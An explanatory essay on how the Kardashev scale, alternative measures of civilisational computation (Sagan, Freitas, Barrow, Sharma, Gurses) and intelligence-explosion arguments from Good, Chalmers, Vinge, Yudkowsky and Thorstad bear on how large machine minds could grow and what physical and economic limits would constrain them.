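# How far minds could grow through successive intelligence explosions, and what would limit them

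## What do the Kardashev scale and the intelligence explosion describe?

The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by the power they use, from that of present-day humanity up to the output of a whole galaxy. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI so effectively that capability rises very fast. A radio astronomer proposed the scale in 1964 while studying which alien transmitters a telescope could detect. A statistician independently proposed the intelligence explosion in 1965 while considering what would follow once a machine could design machines. Some writers on the far future now combine the two ideas. They suppose that machine minds could pass through several explosions in turn, and they use the Kardashev scale to describe how large the later minds could be, since a mind running on a star's output could do far more computation than one running on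 a power station's.

### Kardashev's three types

Nikolai Kardashev, a Soviet radio astronomer, published his classification in a 1964 paper on sending information between civilisations. He calculated how strong a signal from a distant world would have to be for conventional radio telescopes to detect it. The numbers came out very high, so he grouped the possible senders by the power they could command:

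- Type I has a "technological level close to the level presently attained on the earth" and uses about 4 × 10^12 watts, his estimate for humanity in 1964.
- Type II harnesses the energy of its own star, about 4 × 10^26 W for the Sun. His example was a civilisation that had built a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell or swarm of collectors around the star.
- Type III commands energy on the scale of its own galaxy, about 4 × 10^37 W, or the light of a hundred billion Suns.

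Nielsen (2014) points out in *What Kardashev Really Said* that Type II and III civilisations would transmit, while Type I civilisations such as ours would listen.

Type II uses 10^14 times as much power as Type I. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) reports that Kardashev estimated humanity would need about 3,200 years to reach Type II and about 5,800 years to reach Type III if energy use grew by 1 percent a year. The first figure follows from compound growth, since ln(10^14) divided by ln(1.01) is about 3,240. Nielsen puts the actual growth of world energy use in the decade before 2014 at 2.3 percent a year, and at that rate reaching Type II would take about 1,400 years. Neither figure is a forecast, since growth may not continue for a millennium. No survey has yet confirmed a Type II civilisation, so there is no known example to learn from.

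Kardashev chose power as his measure because large uses of it are visible from far away. Ćirković (2016), in *Kardashev's Classification at 50+*, stresses that the scale was a rule of thumb for planning searches and implied nothing about the nature of alien intelligence. Because the scale measures only power, a civilisation that wastes its energy ranks level with one that puts the same power into sophisticated computation. *Kardashev's Conundrum* singles out this limitation, which also applies when people use the scale to describe minds.

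### Sagan's index, and where humanity stands

Three types separated by such gaps are too coarse for most purposes. In 1973 the astronomer Carl Sagan suggested decimal steps: Type 1.0 for 10^16 W, Type 1.1 for 10^17 W, and so on. Later writers turned his suggestion into a formula for the Kardashev index K, with P as power in watts:

K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

Each tenth of a point multiplies the power by ten, and each whole point multiplies it by ten billion. Sagan meant the power a civilisation could use for interstellar communication, but most people now apply the index to its total power.

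Humanity's K can be calculated from world energy supply. Gurses (2026) uses a figure of 600.3 exajoules for 2025 in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*. That is an average of 1.9 × 10^13 W over the year, or about 2 × 10^13 W. The logarithm of 2 × 10^13 is 13.30, and subtracting 6 and dividing by 10 gives a K of 0.73. Other definitions in the literature put modern humanity anywhere from 0.55 to 0.76 (*The Search for Technosignatures*, 2026). All life on Earth has a K of about 0.89, which corresponds to some forty times humanity's power.

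Humanity, at 0.73 on the Kardashev scale, uses about 0.2 percent of the 10^16 watts that define Type 1.0, and would have to multiply its supply some 500 times to get there. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) describes 0.73 as roughly three-quarters of the way to Type 1.0, which is correct on a logarithmic scale but easy to misread as a share of the watts.

There is also real disagreement about what Type I means. Many books and papers define it as a civilisation that uses all the starlight falling on its planet, and Sharma credits that definition to Kardashev himself. Kardashev's text contains nothing of the kind. According to Gurses, the earliest known instance of the starlight reading dates from 1994, thirty years after the original paper. A looser version comes from the engineer Robert Zubrin, for whom a Type I civilisation has achieved full mastery of its planet's resources.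 *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) adopts Zubrin's version and judges humanity to be nearly there. The choice of definition changes the answer a good deal:

| Meaning of Type I | Power (W) | K | Humanity's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kardashev's 1964 level | 4 × 10^12 | 0.66 | Past it, by a factor of almost 5 |
| Sagan's round number | 10^16 | 1.00 | Short by a factor of about 500 |
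| All sunlight that reaches Earth | 1.74 × 10^17 | 1.12 | Short by a factor of about 9,000 |
| Zubrin's mastery of a planet | No fixed figure | None | Nearly there |

Sagan's version has the advantage of defining each type as a fixed number of watts. Kardashev wrote of a civilisation's "own star", but stars differ greatly in brightness, and most in the Milky Way are dimmer than the Sun. A society that captured all the power of a faint red star would fit his description of Type II but fall below 2.0 on the index. The index also spaces the types evenly, whereas Kardashev's own three power levels come out at 0.66, 2.06 and 3.16, so his first step was longer than his second. From here on, K means the index in the formula above, and Type I means 10^16 W.

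### Good's argument and the singularity

The intelligence explosion describes growth in intelligence rather than energy use. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Later quotations often omit that condition.

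The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out the steps of the argument in *The Singularity*. Suppose people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can then design something more intelligent than anything people can design, and therefore more intelligent than itself, since people designed it. The same reasoning applies to its successor. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines. Chalmers expects this sequence to reach systems as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems, which some people deny. Chalmers also allows that what he calls defeaters, such as a disaster, a loss of interest or a deliberate decision to stop, could prevent this outcome.

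Good's reasoning supports the claim that each machine can outperform its predecessor, but it also leaves open by how much. An endless series of improvements need not lead very far. If one generation improves on the last by 10 percent, the next by 5 percent, the next by 2.5 percent and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. Whether the gains grow, hold steady or shrink is an empirical question, and most of the serious disagreement about intelligence explosions is about this question.

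Chalmers also distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines get faster but not smarter. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the machines, as they experience it. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The machines then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The sum 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on is 4, so speed would become infinite within four years. Chalmers notes that physics rules this out. Speed and intelligence might still both rise until they approached physical limits, and human brains are probably nowhere near those limits.

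Much of this discussion uses the term "singularity". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge first applied it to the arrival of superhuman intelligence in 1983 and popularized it ten years later. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used it to mean a point beyond which existing models of the future fail because something more intelligent than people is driving events. Others use the word loosely for any bewildering technological acceleration, or strictly for the mathematical case in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Because the word has several meanings, "intelligence explosion" is the more useful term.

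Vinge considered how the singularity might fail to happen. A minority of researchers at a 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed. If they were right, the computers of the time could have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Hardware progress would then level off because nobody could automate the design work needed to sustain it, and the world would have very powerful machines but no intelligence explosion.

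Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a definition close to Good's in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). An intelligence explosion occurs if AI creates better AI, which creates better AI again, and this feedback makes progress very fast. The feedback can run through software, chip design or chip factories.

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and as of October 2026 that period has not ended. By the AI laboratories' own measures, AI now does a growing share of AI research. Nobody has shown a self-sustaining explosion, in which each round of improvement by AI leads to the next one faster without more people, chips or money from outside.

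### Three ways to exceed a human mind

"More intelligent than a human" can mean several things, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted them into three forms in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. Vinge's example is a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. One week for the jailers gives the prisoner about 19,000 years to plan his escape.

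A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. One example would be a research institute of a million human-level programs that divide a problem among themselves and share every result. Companies and scientific fields already work this way on a much smaller scale.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and vastly smarter. This is the hardest of the three to picture, so people compare the gap between it and a human to the gap between a human and an animal such as a dog. Vinge, who called this "strong superhumanity", asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He evidently doubted it, although he allowed that rewiring the dog's mind first might change the result.

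### Units for counting computation

Estimates in this field span such wide ranges that most writers count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and often only the power of ten in an estimate is reliable. Three orders of magnitude is a factor of a thousand.

AI computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second, and FLOP/J is the number per joule of energy. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, performed 1.81 × 10^18 FLOP/s on a standard test while drawing 29.7 megawatts, or about 6 × 10^10 FLOP/J. AI chips reach much higher figures, partly because they use less precise numbers, so FLOP counts from different machines are not always comparable.

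Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a new training method produces an equally good model with a tenth of the FLOP, the same chips now supply ten times the effective compute. Forethought estimates that a human uses something like 10^24 FLOP of brain activity to learn what an adult knows. If the first AI at the level of top human experts takes 10^29 FLOP to train, its software will be 100,000 times less efficient than human learning. In 2025, Forethought estimated that effective training compute was doubling about every three months, or growing tenfold about every ten months.

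Effective compute is an input, so Forethought uses past experience to convert it into capability. It treats an increase of roughly three orders of magnitude as one jump in capability, as large as the one from OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to GPT-3. This conversion holds only if the recent relationship between compute and capability continues.

Energy matters here because computers use it for every operation. The most computation a civilisation can sustain is its power multiplied by the share it gives to computers and by the FLOP it gets per joule. At constant efficiency, a rise of one whole point in K would allow ten billion times as much computation. That measures how much thinking a civilisation could do, not how good the thinking would be. Ten billion times the power could run ten billion dog minds in place of one, and Vinge's doubt would apply to all of them. Successive explosions therefore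 raise two questions. The first is how many more orders of magnitude of effective compute they could deliver before energy, heat, signal delay or economics prevented further growth. The second is whether a mind with that much more compute would grasp things that a smaller mind never could, or would only reach the same conclusions sooner.

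## How can minds and civilisations be ranked by how much they can think?

K measures power regardless of what it is used for, so since 1973 several writers have proposed scales that measure something closer to thought. None has become standard, and humanity's rank depends heavily on which scale you use.

### Sagan's information scale

Alongside his decimal power types, Sagan, in *The Cosmic Connection*, ranked civilisations by how much information they store. The chapter has the title "Twenty Questions", after the guessing game, and the unit is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. A civilisation with 10^6 bits, roughly the content of one book, received the letter A. The letter B stood for 10^7 bits, and so on up to Z for 10^31. Letters leave no room for decimals, so later writers put stored bits into the formula for K in place of watts:

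information index = (log10 of stored bits − 6) / 10

Sagan thought 10^14 or 10^15 bits might describe humanity in 1973. Centauri Dreams' *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (2021) puts the corresponding index at 0.8 or 0.9. Gurses extrapolates from a census of the world's storage to about 10^23 bits today, an index of 1.7.

The index has therefore risen by 0.8 or 0.9 in about fifty years, reflecting at least a hundred million times as many bits, while K has barely changed from Sagan's 0.7. Humanity surely does not understand a hundred million times more than it did in 1973. The index counts bits regardless of their content, so a second copy of a film adds as many as the first, and either can contain more than a physics library. Bits that nobody reads count in full, so a sealed archive could rank above a working mind. The total also depends on which data one includes. Sharma cites up to 2 × 10^23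 bytes for the world's data in 2024, sixteen times as many bits as Gurses's figure, although the difference on a logarithmic index is only about 0.1.

### The Sentience Quotient

Robert Freitas, an American researcher, measured processing instead of storage. Freitas (1984), in *Xenopsychology*, an essay on alien minds for the science-fiction magazine *Analog*, defined a Sentience Quotient, or SQ:

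SQ = log10 (I / M)

Here I is the number of bits a brain can process per second and M is its mass in kilograms. Freitas divided by mass because a lighter brain has less signal delay and heat build-up.

Freitas took a human neuron to weigh about 10^-10 kg and to process between 1,000 and 3,000 bits per second. Dividing 1,000 by 10^-10 gives 10^13, whose logarithm is 13. The higher rate gives 13.5, and Freitas settled on +13 for humans. The number of neurons doesn't affect the result, because doubling it doubles both the bits processed per second and the mass.

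The dumbest brain Freitas could imagine was a single neuron with the mass of the universe, 10^52 kg, that took the age of the universe, 10^18 seconds, to process one bit. Its SQ is −70. For the upper end of the scale, he used an argument by Hans Bremermann. Suppose a brain represents bits as energy levels. In a measurement lasting T seconds, the smallest distinguishable difference in energy is h/T, where h is Planck's constant. A brain of mass m has a total energy of mc², so it can process at most mc²T/h bits in that time, or mc²/h bits per second. That is about 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram, an SQ of +50.

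Computers of the time scored poorly. Freitas gave the Apple II home computer +5 and the Cray-1 supercomputer about +9. The same calculation now puts computers ahead of human brains. By Gurses's figures, an Nvidia DGX H200 server has eight processors that each perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The server therefore processes about 1.3 × 10^17 bits per second and weighs about 130 kg, which gives it an SQ of +15. The comparison is loose because nobody knows how many bits of a computer's work correspond to a neuron's.

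Even the human value differs by a factor of a thousand between two reasonable ways of counting. Freitas had put it at about 10 in *Xenology* (1979), a book he circulated privately before the essay. He multiplied 10^10 neurons by 1,000 connections each and 1,000 bits per second to get 10^16. He then divided by 10^4 because so much of the brain's activity is redundant, and by 100 kg because he counted the whole body. The result is 10^10 bits per second per kilogram.

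A worse problem with SQ is that all animals with neurons, from insects to mammals, score within several points of humans. Freitas took this to show that rotifers, honeybees and humans get similar processing out of each gram of nerve tissue. But it also means that a high SQ cannot be what separates a person from a bee. Freitas conceded that SQ measures only maximum potential, and that a very small or badly programmed brain with a high score could still be very stupid.

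In the 1979 book, Freitas also guessed that a new kind of awareness might appear every ten points, with simple reactivity at 0, consciousness at 10, and four more levels up to "universality" at 50, where one mind could grasp the workings of a whole inhabited universe. He called this scheme, which resembles the toposophic levels of later speculation, purely speculative. It is also hard to reconcile with his 1984 numbers, which would put the honeybee at or near the threshold for consciousness.

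### Barrow's scale of small things

In his 1998 book *Impossibility*, the physicist John Barrow ranked civilisations by the smallest objects they can manipulate. He reasoned that engineering on the largest scales takes huge amounts of energy, whereas people had found it cheaper to work on ever smaller ones. Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2023) lists seven levels, from objects of a civilisation's own size down to the structure of space and time. Barrow supplied no formula. Someone has to judge whether a civilisation has mastered each level, and the verdicts differ:

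| Level | Object | Humanity according to Barrow, 1998 | Humanity according to Gurses, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Things of our own size | Reached long ago | Reached |
| II | Genes | Reached in several respects | Reached |
| III | Molecules | Some abilities | Reached |
| IV | Atoms | Only just entered | Reached in the laboratory |
| V | Atomic nuclei | Struggling to hold it | Reached in the laboratory |
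| VI | Elementary particles | Not reached | Reached in the laboratory |
| Omega | Space and time | Not reached | No known way to begin |

Ćirković was stricter than either and placed humanity at about level II. They disagree because they define mastery differently. Barrow credited humanity with some of level V because it has nuclear power and nuclear explosions. Gurses rejects that evidence because a reactor transmutes nuclei in bulk without setting the state of any individual nucleus. Gurses instead credits humanity with levels V and VI because laboratories can control the spin of a single nucleus and a single electron.

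The scale doesn't measure quantity, so a laboratory that can place a single atom ranks as high as an industry that builds everything atom by atom. It relates to thinking only indirectly, in that smaller parts let a computer do more operations in the same space. The philosopher Clément Vidal therefore pairs it with Kardashev's scale and gives a civilisation two ranks, one for energy and one for fineness of control. Centauri Dreams reports his conjecture that advanced civilisations would gather around black holes to use their energy and to compute more densely.

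### Types defined by machine intelligence

Civilisations could be ranked directly by intelligence. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (Corbet, 2025) briefly discusses this idea while addressing the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why the galaxy shows no sign of other civilisations when one would have had ample time to spread across it. In Corbet's example, a Type I civilisation has machines as intelligent as one person, a Type II civilisation has machines that match the whole population of a planet, and a Type III civilisation has machines that match all the populations of a galaxy.

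Corbet said that this would be much harder to apply than Kardashev's scale because intelligence is so hard to measure. It would be harder still for a species whose intelligence lies in the group, such as insects that coordinate through traces they leave in their surroundings. Corbet mentioned spacecraft speed and lifespan as other possible measures, but decided that the Kardashev levels, though crude, had no obvious better replacement.

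Counting heads also makes the steps very uneven. Type II is about eight billion times above Type I. Corbet estimates that the galaxy holds around 10^5 civilisations, though he admits the figure is somewhat arbitrary. If each were as populous as ours, Type III would be only 10^5 times above Type II, and if humanity were alone the two types would be identical. Counting heads also assumes that a group's intelligence is the sum of its members', yet eight billion people working separately on a problem may achieve less than one well-run institute.

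### Sharma's brain-equivalents

Sharma avoids measuring intelligence and asks how much computation each Kardashev type could power. The formula multiplies the share of power that goes to computing (f) by the power itself (P) and the hardware's efficiency (η):

C = f × P × η

If P is in watts and η is in FLOP/J, C is in FLOP/s. Dividing C by the computing rate of one human brain converts it to brain-equivalents.

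Sharma uses 10^12 FLOP/J for η. This is about seventeen times what El Capitan achieves and a quarter of Nvidia's stated peak for its B200 chip in 16-bit training. Real workloads fall short of the peak because they also use energy for memory, networks and cooling.

The brain's computing rate is harder to estimate, because it is unclear which events in a brain count as operations. Counting only the spikes that cross synapses, the junctions between neurons, gives about 10^15 operations per second. Neurons also combine signals in their dendrites, the branches that receive them, and counting this raises the estimate. Adding slower chemical signalling and the activity of glia, the brain's other cells, brings it to about 10^17. Sharma uses 10^16 as a middle value but elsewhere in the preprint allows for 10^18.

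With these values, all the energy humanity now uses would support 2 × 10^13 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s. Dividing by 10^16 gives two billion brain-equivalents. The other rows follow in the same way, with the Sun's full output standing for Type II:

| Civilisation | Power (W) | FLOP/s with all power | Brain-equivalents with all power | Brain-equivalents with 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity in 2025 | 2 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^7 |
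| Type I | 10^16 | 10^28 | 10^12 | 10^10 |
| Type II | 3.8 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^38 | 3.8 × 10^22 | 3.8 × 10^20 |
| Type III | 4 × 10^37 | 4 × 10^49 | 4 × 10^33 | 4 × 10^31 |

No civilisation could give all its power to computers, so f, the share that goes to computing, matters a great deal. Data centres drew an average of 4.7 × 10^10 W in 2024, which Sharma calculates as 0.24 percent of world primary energy (the energy in fuel and other sources before conversion). Sharma assumes that between 5 and 30 percent of this computing was AI work and that data centres drew 1.3 W for each watt used in computing. This gives 1.8 to 11 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or roughly 200,000 to 1.1 million brain-equivalents. Sharma also writes that tens of millions of brain-equivalents already exist, but even the lowest estimate of the brain's computing rate gives at most 11 million.

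The ceiling for today's energy is also too high, because Sharma's η refers to joules of electricity while P is primary energy. Gurses calculates that in 2025 the world used 2.3 joules of primary energy for each joule of electricity it delivered. Correcting for this lowers the ceiling from two billion brain-equivalents to about 900 million.

The choice of efficiency, η, changes the answer even more. A human brain runs on about 20 W, so 2 × 10^13 W could power a trillion brains, whatever the brain's rate in FLOP/s. Sharma's figure for machines is 500 times smaller because hardware at 10^12 FLOP/J would need 10,000 W to match one brain at the middle estimate of its rate. Sharma takes one brain-equivalent for each of ten billion people as a mark of abundance. At today's 10^12 FLOP/J, that would take five times the energy humanity uses. It would take 50 percent at 10^13 FLOP/J, 5 percent at 10^14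 and 0.5 percent at 10^15. Sharma's three scenarios for 2035 use these last three efficiencies.

A higher estimate of the brain's computation has the opposite effect, reducing the number of brain-equivalents the same machines supply. The figure of two billion for present-day energy becomes 20 billion if a brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, 200 million at 10^17, and 20 million at 10^18. Sharma puts the combined uncertainty at 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude either way. The ratios between the table's rows are much more reliable than the counts, because every row uses the same η and the same brain estimate.

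Sharma also estimates how quickly AI training is using up this headroom. The largest training runs of 2026 take an estimated 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 83 gigawatt-hours at 10^12 FLOP/J. If their size keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, a run in 2035 will be about 80,000 times larger and, without more efficient hardware, would consume some 4 percent of the world's annual energy supply. As a stress test, Sharma also considers tenfold annual growth, at which a single 2035 run on the same hardware would need nearly 500 times the annual supply. Even if the energy for training rose a thousandfold, η would then have to reach about 10^18 FLOP/J, close to the thermodynamic limit for ordinary computing at room temperature.

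Sharma concludes that physical capacity does not limit machine cognition, and that the main question is who gets access to it. This holds for a Type I civilisation, which could supply a brain-equivalent for each of ten billion people with 1 percent of its power. It is much less convincing for humanity today, because at current efficiency the entire energy supply would provide one brain-equivalent for every four people and leave nothing for food or heating.

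### Gurses's capability index

Sharma's unit depends on a guess about brains, whereas Gurses counts a physical event called a control operation. A control operation sets a two-valued property of matter to a value chosen in advance, regardless of its previous value. A logic gate that overwrites its output performs one. A ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins, selects one of twenty amino acids at each step, which counts as log2 20, or about 4.3, operations. Burning fuel and mixing liquids don't count as control operations because they change matter without setting each part of it to a chosen state.

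If an operation costs ε joules, a civilisation with power P can perform at most

Ω = P / ε

operations per second. This is Sharma's formula with all power going to computing and with 1/ε in place of η. Gurses then puts it on a logarithmic scale, where it splits into two parts:

Ξ = K + B, with B = (1/10) × log10 (ε₀ / ε)

The capability index Ξ (xi) is the sum of the Kardashev index K and an efficiency index B. Cutting the energy used per operation tenfold raises B by 0.1, just as a tenfold increase in power raises K by 0.1.

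The reference energy ε₀ is 2.6 × 10^-23 J, the Landauer limit at 2.725 K. The Landauer limit is the least heat that must be released when resetting a bit whose previous value was random, and it is proportional to the temperature at which the heat finally leaves. Heat flows only towards something colder, and the coldest surroundings now open to every civilisation are the night sky, which radiation left over from the early universe keeps at 2.725 K. Since that temperature is the same for everyone, the scale does not depend on a civilisation's planet or star. An operation that uses ε₀ has B = 0, and one that uses more energy has a negative B. A civilisation that sheds its heat into today's sky therefore cannot have a Ξ above its K, at least for operations that reset random bits.

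Humanity is well below the ceiling. A modern logic gate uses 6.5 × 10^-16 J each time it switches, which takes 1.5 × 10^-15 J of primary energy. That is 7.8 orders of magnitude above the floor, so B is −0.78. Adding a K of 0.73 gives a Ξ of −0.05. If all of humanity's energy went into switching such gates, they could switch 1.3 × 10^28 times a second in total. About 0.20 of the shortfall in B is because computers shed their heat at room temperature, and the other 0.57 comes from the gates themselves. A whole machine is less efficient than a bare gate. El Capitan has a B of −1.04, and running all of humanity's energy through such machines would give a Ξ of −0.31.

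Improving efficiency would at first raise Ξ more than increasing power. Bringing gates down to the heat floor at room temperature would raise it by 0.57, while reaching Type I with today's gates would raise it by only 0.27 and require about 500 times as much energy. Further growth in power could eventually add more, since going from Type I to Type II raises Ξ by a full point. Closing the whole gap in efficiency would raise it by 0.78, and the last 0.20 of that would need ever larger radiators.

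Most of the growth in Ξ since the 1940s has come from efficiency. Between ENIAC, an electronic computer of that decade, and El Capitan, the energy used per operation fell by 12.7 orders of magnitude, while the world's power supply rose by only 0.8 orders of magnitude. Power therefore accounted for only 6 percent of the gain. Before electronic computers, humanity's capacity to calculate grew mainly with its energy supply, because the energy used per operation fell only from about 12 J on an abacus to 2.2 J on a mechanical calculator of 1913.

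Gurses's result also implies that moving from atoms to nuclei would not lower the minimum energy needed to reset a random bit. That minimum is the same at every level of Barrow's scale, because the reset removes the same amount of disorder whether an atom or a lever holds the bit. Working with smaller things therefore need not keep reducing the energy per operation, contrary to a natural reading of the scale. Real devices did use less energy as they shrank, and miniaturisation accounts for around 5 of the 11.7 orders of magnitude by which switching energy has fallen since 1950.

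Gurses's index does not count logic that can run backwards, including the logical steps of a quantum computer, because such logic has no minimum heat per step. A civilisation that thought mostly in this way could do far more than its Ξ suggests. Ξ also does not measure how far operations can build on one another. At the minimum heat per operation, a Type III civilisation could perform 3.5 × 10^58 operations per second, but light would take about 50,000 years to cross the radiator that sheds their heat, so most of the operations could not affect one another.

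### Operations and understanding

Suppose two data centres run identical machines equally hard, one searching for proofs and the other producing random numbers. They have the same Sentience Quotient, brain-equivalents and Ξ. Gurses acknowledges that a random pattern and a working machine count the same if they contain the same number of specified bits. The second data centre would rank higher on Sagan's scale if it stored its random numbers. Of these proposals, only Corbet's types refer to what a machine can work out or understand, but they have no unit or test.

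Brain-equivalents need the most care because the term can be misread as a count of human minds. Sharma warns that 10^16 FLOP/s of hardware may not reproduce a human mind, and what it can do depends on the software. If the software were 100,000 times less efficient at learning than a human, as in Forethought's example, a Type I civilisation's trillion brain-equivalents would learn only as fast as ten million people.

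## Why expect more than one intelligence explosion?

A civilisation with plenty of hardware still needs good minds to run on it, so the case for very large minds depends on whether minds can keep improving their own design. People have given three different reasons to expect that improvement to continue through successive bursts. Some argue from the logic of machines that design machines. Others, mostly in fiction, picture intelligence as a series of levels, each requiring a new kind of mind. A few economists point to the past, when world output seems to have shifted to much faster growth at least twice.

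### Machines that design better machines

Chalmers turned Good's argument into explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for the vastly more intelligent machines at the far end of the sequence. Barring disasters or a decision to stop, he argues:

1. There will be AI before long, meaning within centuries.
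2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce geniuses. Copying a brain in software has the same drawback, since past a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising, because their users could improve the algorithm or run it for longer.

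The step from AI+ to AI++ works by induction. Suppose the first AI+ is, say, 1.1 times as intelligent as its creator, and each machine then creates a successor that beats it by at least the same ratio. The machines would reach a hundred times the starting level within 49 generations. This depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A designer that is 10 percent more intelligent must be able to produce something 10 percent more intelligent than the old designer could. The thesis only has to hold in one line of descent, for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++.

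Chalmers admits that the thesis also depends on the choice of scale. If the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, such as its logarithm, so he limits the argument to measures that roughly match intuition. He also offers a version that doesn't require general intelligence, only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that improves with the first, such as scientific reasoning.

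Adding speed makes the argument more dramatic. In November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his warnings about AI, published *Staring Into the Singularity*, an essay containing a version of the speed explosion that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had proposed in 1985. The first doubling of speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so even an endless series fits within four years. The scenario therefore implies a date as well as rapid growth. The twentieth doubling would take two minutes and leave the machines running a million times faster than at the start. Chalmers imagines each generation also being 10 percent more intelligent than the last. Twenty generations would multiply intelligence by only 6.7, so the early part of such an explosion would be almost entirely a gain in speed.

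The finite date requires that the designers run on the computers they design, which human engineers do not. Yudkowsky made this point himself in a later essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, and thought it would be a mistake to expect their progress to fall back to its 1998 level. The finite date also requires each doubling to take about as much work as the last. If each took twice as much, the doublings would arrive every two years indefinitely, which is ordinary exponential growth, and if each took three times as much, the gaps between them would keep growing.

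Yudkowsky's 1996 forecast was a singularity by 2021. Yudkowsky has since called everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that explosive growth would follow. He argues that accelerating growth sustained over several orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, and that Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with a single example. Chalmers suggests that Alan Turing's ability as a designer was not so far above the average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that one success from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, can't show that returns stay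 high for generations, and he doubts that the gap between Turing and an average person was small. These criticisms are fair, and they leave the proportionality thesis as a plausible guess.

His next objection is that good ideas get harder to find. Many social scientists think researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ones take longer to find. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty drugs approved by the American regulator. By the 2000s, it yielded less than one. Chip capacity kept doubling about every two years, in line with Moore's law, but the research effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

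In chip research, the effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold over about 21 doublings, or roughly 14 percent per doubling. If Yudkowsky's machines faced the same rising difficulty, each interval would be 0.57 times as long as the last instead of half as long, and the intervals would add up to 4.7 years instead of 4. So ideas can get harder to find without preventing an explosion, as long as the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, found the same in economic growth models, where output can explode despite rising difficulty because a richer world can pay for more research.

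But the 4.7-year figure holds only if better chips require nothing except thought, and Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer here. If programmers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole will never run more than ten times faster. Making chips also requires mining, construction and a lot of energy, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. He adds that some physical limits are already close. The best circuits use transistors only about ten times the diameter of an atom, and engineers can push only so much power through a circuit before it overheats. Chalmers accepts that feedback loops in nature usually run out of some resource, but he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+.

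Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware it runs on. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose by a factor of 33 million, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing brought only linear gains in performance. A blog post from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, charts computer chess ratings since the 1980s and shows that they rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years.

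Straight lines of this kind are weaker evidence than they look, for the reason Chalmers gave about scales. A chess player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64 percent, which corresponds to odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether chess programs have improved linearly or exponentially therefore depends on whether one measures improvement by rating or by odds. Nobody has met Thorstad's challenge to supply a better measure of intelligence, because no scale gives "twice as intelligent" an agreed meaning.

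Thorstad's objections are also mainly about speed. In the model that Bostrom proposed in *Superintelligence*, a machine's intelligence would double in 7.5 months and approach infinity at 18 months. Thorstad reasonably asks for more evidence than Bostrom gives, but he also calculates that intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2 percent a year, and twenty years if it doubled every two years. Neither would be an explosion in Bostrom's sense, but both would reach the same level. Rising difficulty and bottlenecks limit how large minds eventually become only if they stop growth altogether.

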